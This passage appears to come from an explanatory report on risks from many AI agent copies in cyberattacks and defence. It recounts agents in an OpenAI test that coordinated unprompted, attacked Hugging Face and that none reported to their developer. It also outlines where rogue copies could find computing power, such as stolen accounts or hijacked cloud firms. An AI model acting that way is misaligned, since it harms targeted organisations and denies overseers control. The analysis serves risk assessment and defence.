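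Sending the copies to different targets would usually make more sense. If a thousand copies each attack a different network with a 1% chance of success, about ten will get in, and a defender who notices one attack doesn't immediately protect the other 999 networks. Large numbers of copies are therefore probably a greater danger to many poorly defended organisations than to one well-defended target. Attackers have already used AI in this way on a smaller scale. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, against about 30 organisations. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026).

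### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had started a difficult cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the incident with METR. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them made contact through a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

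The agents sent an average of about 58 messages and files each, compared with about 270 messages per agent in the Navier–Stokes run. They formed a large hierarchy that nobody had designed, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). When the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its work to a successor with more, which assigned jobs to the others.

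The size of the run made this sort of event more likely. If only one agent in 10,000 would set up such a board, a run of 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of including at least one that does, and the others then only have to join it.

Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did. If each had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance of nobody reporting would have been about 1 in 170,000. Their decisions weren't independent, because they had similar training and could read one another's messages, and that is a reason for concern. A secret plan among 1,200 people would probably be much more likely to leak.

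### Where the computing power would come from

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were running on chips that OpenAI was paying for. An AI could keep running after its developer tried to stop it only if it had a copy of its own weights and other chips to run them on.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* estimates the computing resources needed to run an AI that could do the work of a criminal group of about ten experienced hackers without human help. The paper suggests such systems may be possible by the end of the decade. The first set-up might need tens to hundreds of H100 chips and tens to hundreds of virtual machines, one for each human-equivalent worker, which suggests roughly one worker per chip.

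At the Amazon price that Milkweed uses, about $12 an hour per chip, renting 100 H100s would cost about $29,000 a day. A group with a million dollars could pay for five weeks. A million H100s would cost about $290 million a day, if that many were available to rent.

An attacker could also steal computing power. Sysdig, a security company, once estimated that a business whose AI account was stolen could be billed up to $46,000 a day in the worst case. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, that would pay for the text that about 260 agents would write at the pace of the Navier–Stokes team, but not for the text they would read. Sysdig also cites a count of about 175,000 privately run model servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Most of these can probably run only small models, because the weights of a large open model take up 150 to 800 gigabytes.

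Small cloud companies are a more worrying possibility. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has warned that rogue agents will try to take over one of these companies to run more copies of themselves, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*. The third row of the table is for a hypothetical company with 10,000 H100s, each running one to five workers.

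| Source of computing power | Size | Copies it might support |
|---|---|---|
| First set-up for an autonomous hacking AI | tens to hundreds of H100s | tens to hundreds |
| One stolen account, in the worst case | $46,000 a day | about 260 |
| A small cloud company | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Exposed model servers | about 175,000 servers | up to 175,000 at one each, mostly of small models |
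| Enough chips for a million copies | 200,000 to 1 million H100s | 1 million |

Attackers would find it hard to hide a million copies. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing, and can cut off a customer's access at any time. A million H100s would also draw up to 700 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces, while a hundred would draw up to 70 kilowatts, which would be hard to notice in a data centre.

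The need for chips is therefore a good warning sign for a very large attack, but probably not for a team of a hundred. A small team could try to earn or steal enough to grow, but each step would expose it to identity checks, account closures and computer owners who notice unexplained activity. In a 2025 evaluation called RepliBench, agents could set up rented servers but failed every identity check. Models have improved a lot since then, so identity checks may no longer be much of a barrier. Karnofsky also suggests that human allies could rent the servers, and the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm.

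Copies that never leave their developer's data centre avoid most of these checks. Their electricity use and bill look normal because the developer meant to run them, so the developer has to watch what the copies are doing.

### Defenders can run copies too

Large companies and governments will usually have far more chips than an attacker and can use them to look for flaws in their own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test version of their own platform for flaws. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

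Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with chance c, and defenders independently find and fix each one in time with the same chance. On average, the number left for the attackers to use is:

usable flaws = 100 × c × (1 − c)

This gives 9 usable flaws when c is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and about 1 when it is 99%. As both sides run more copies, attackers gain at first because they find flaws that defenders haven't fixed. Later, defenders gain because few unfixed flaws are left. But an attacker may need only one, and even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, there is a 63% chance that at least one is still usable.

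If attackers and defenders run copies of the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side starts first. If a developer gives defenders its newest model a few months early, they can fix most of what attackers' copies would later find. But that head start may be short. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* puts the usual gap between the leading models and those anyone can download at about three months. AISI found a gap of six to ten months on cyber tasks in 2025, which has since narrowed.

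Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. The system in the DARPA contest patched 61% of the planted flaws, compared with the 77% it found. Outside a contest, someone has to test each repair and install it on every affected machine, which may mean shutting down a hospital system or a factory. Attackers can use unreliable tools, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality.

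*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the race between finding and fixing flaws. When AI made both sides four times faster, the typical number of open flaws stayed the same, but successful attacks became more frequent because attackers also exploited those flaws faster. When only the attackers used AI, the number of open flaws rose substantially. Organisations with old software and few security staff are the most likely to face AI-equipped attackers without AI defences of their own, however many copies the largest companies can run.
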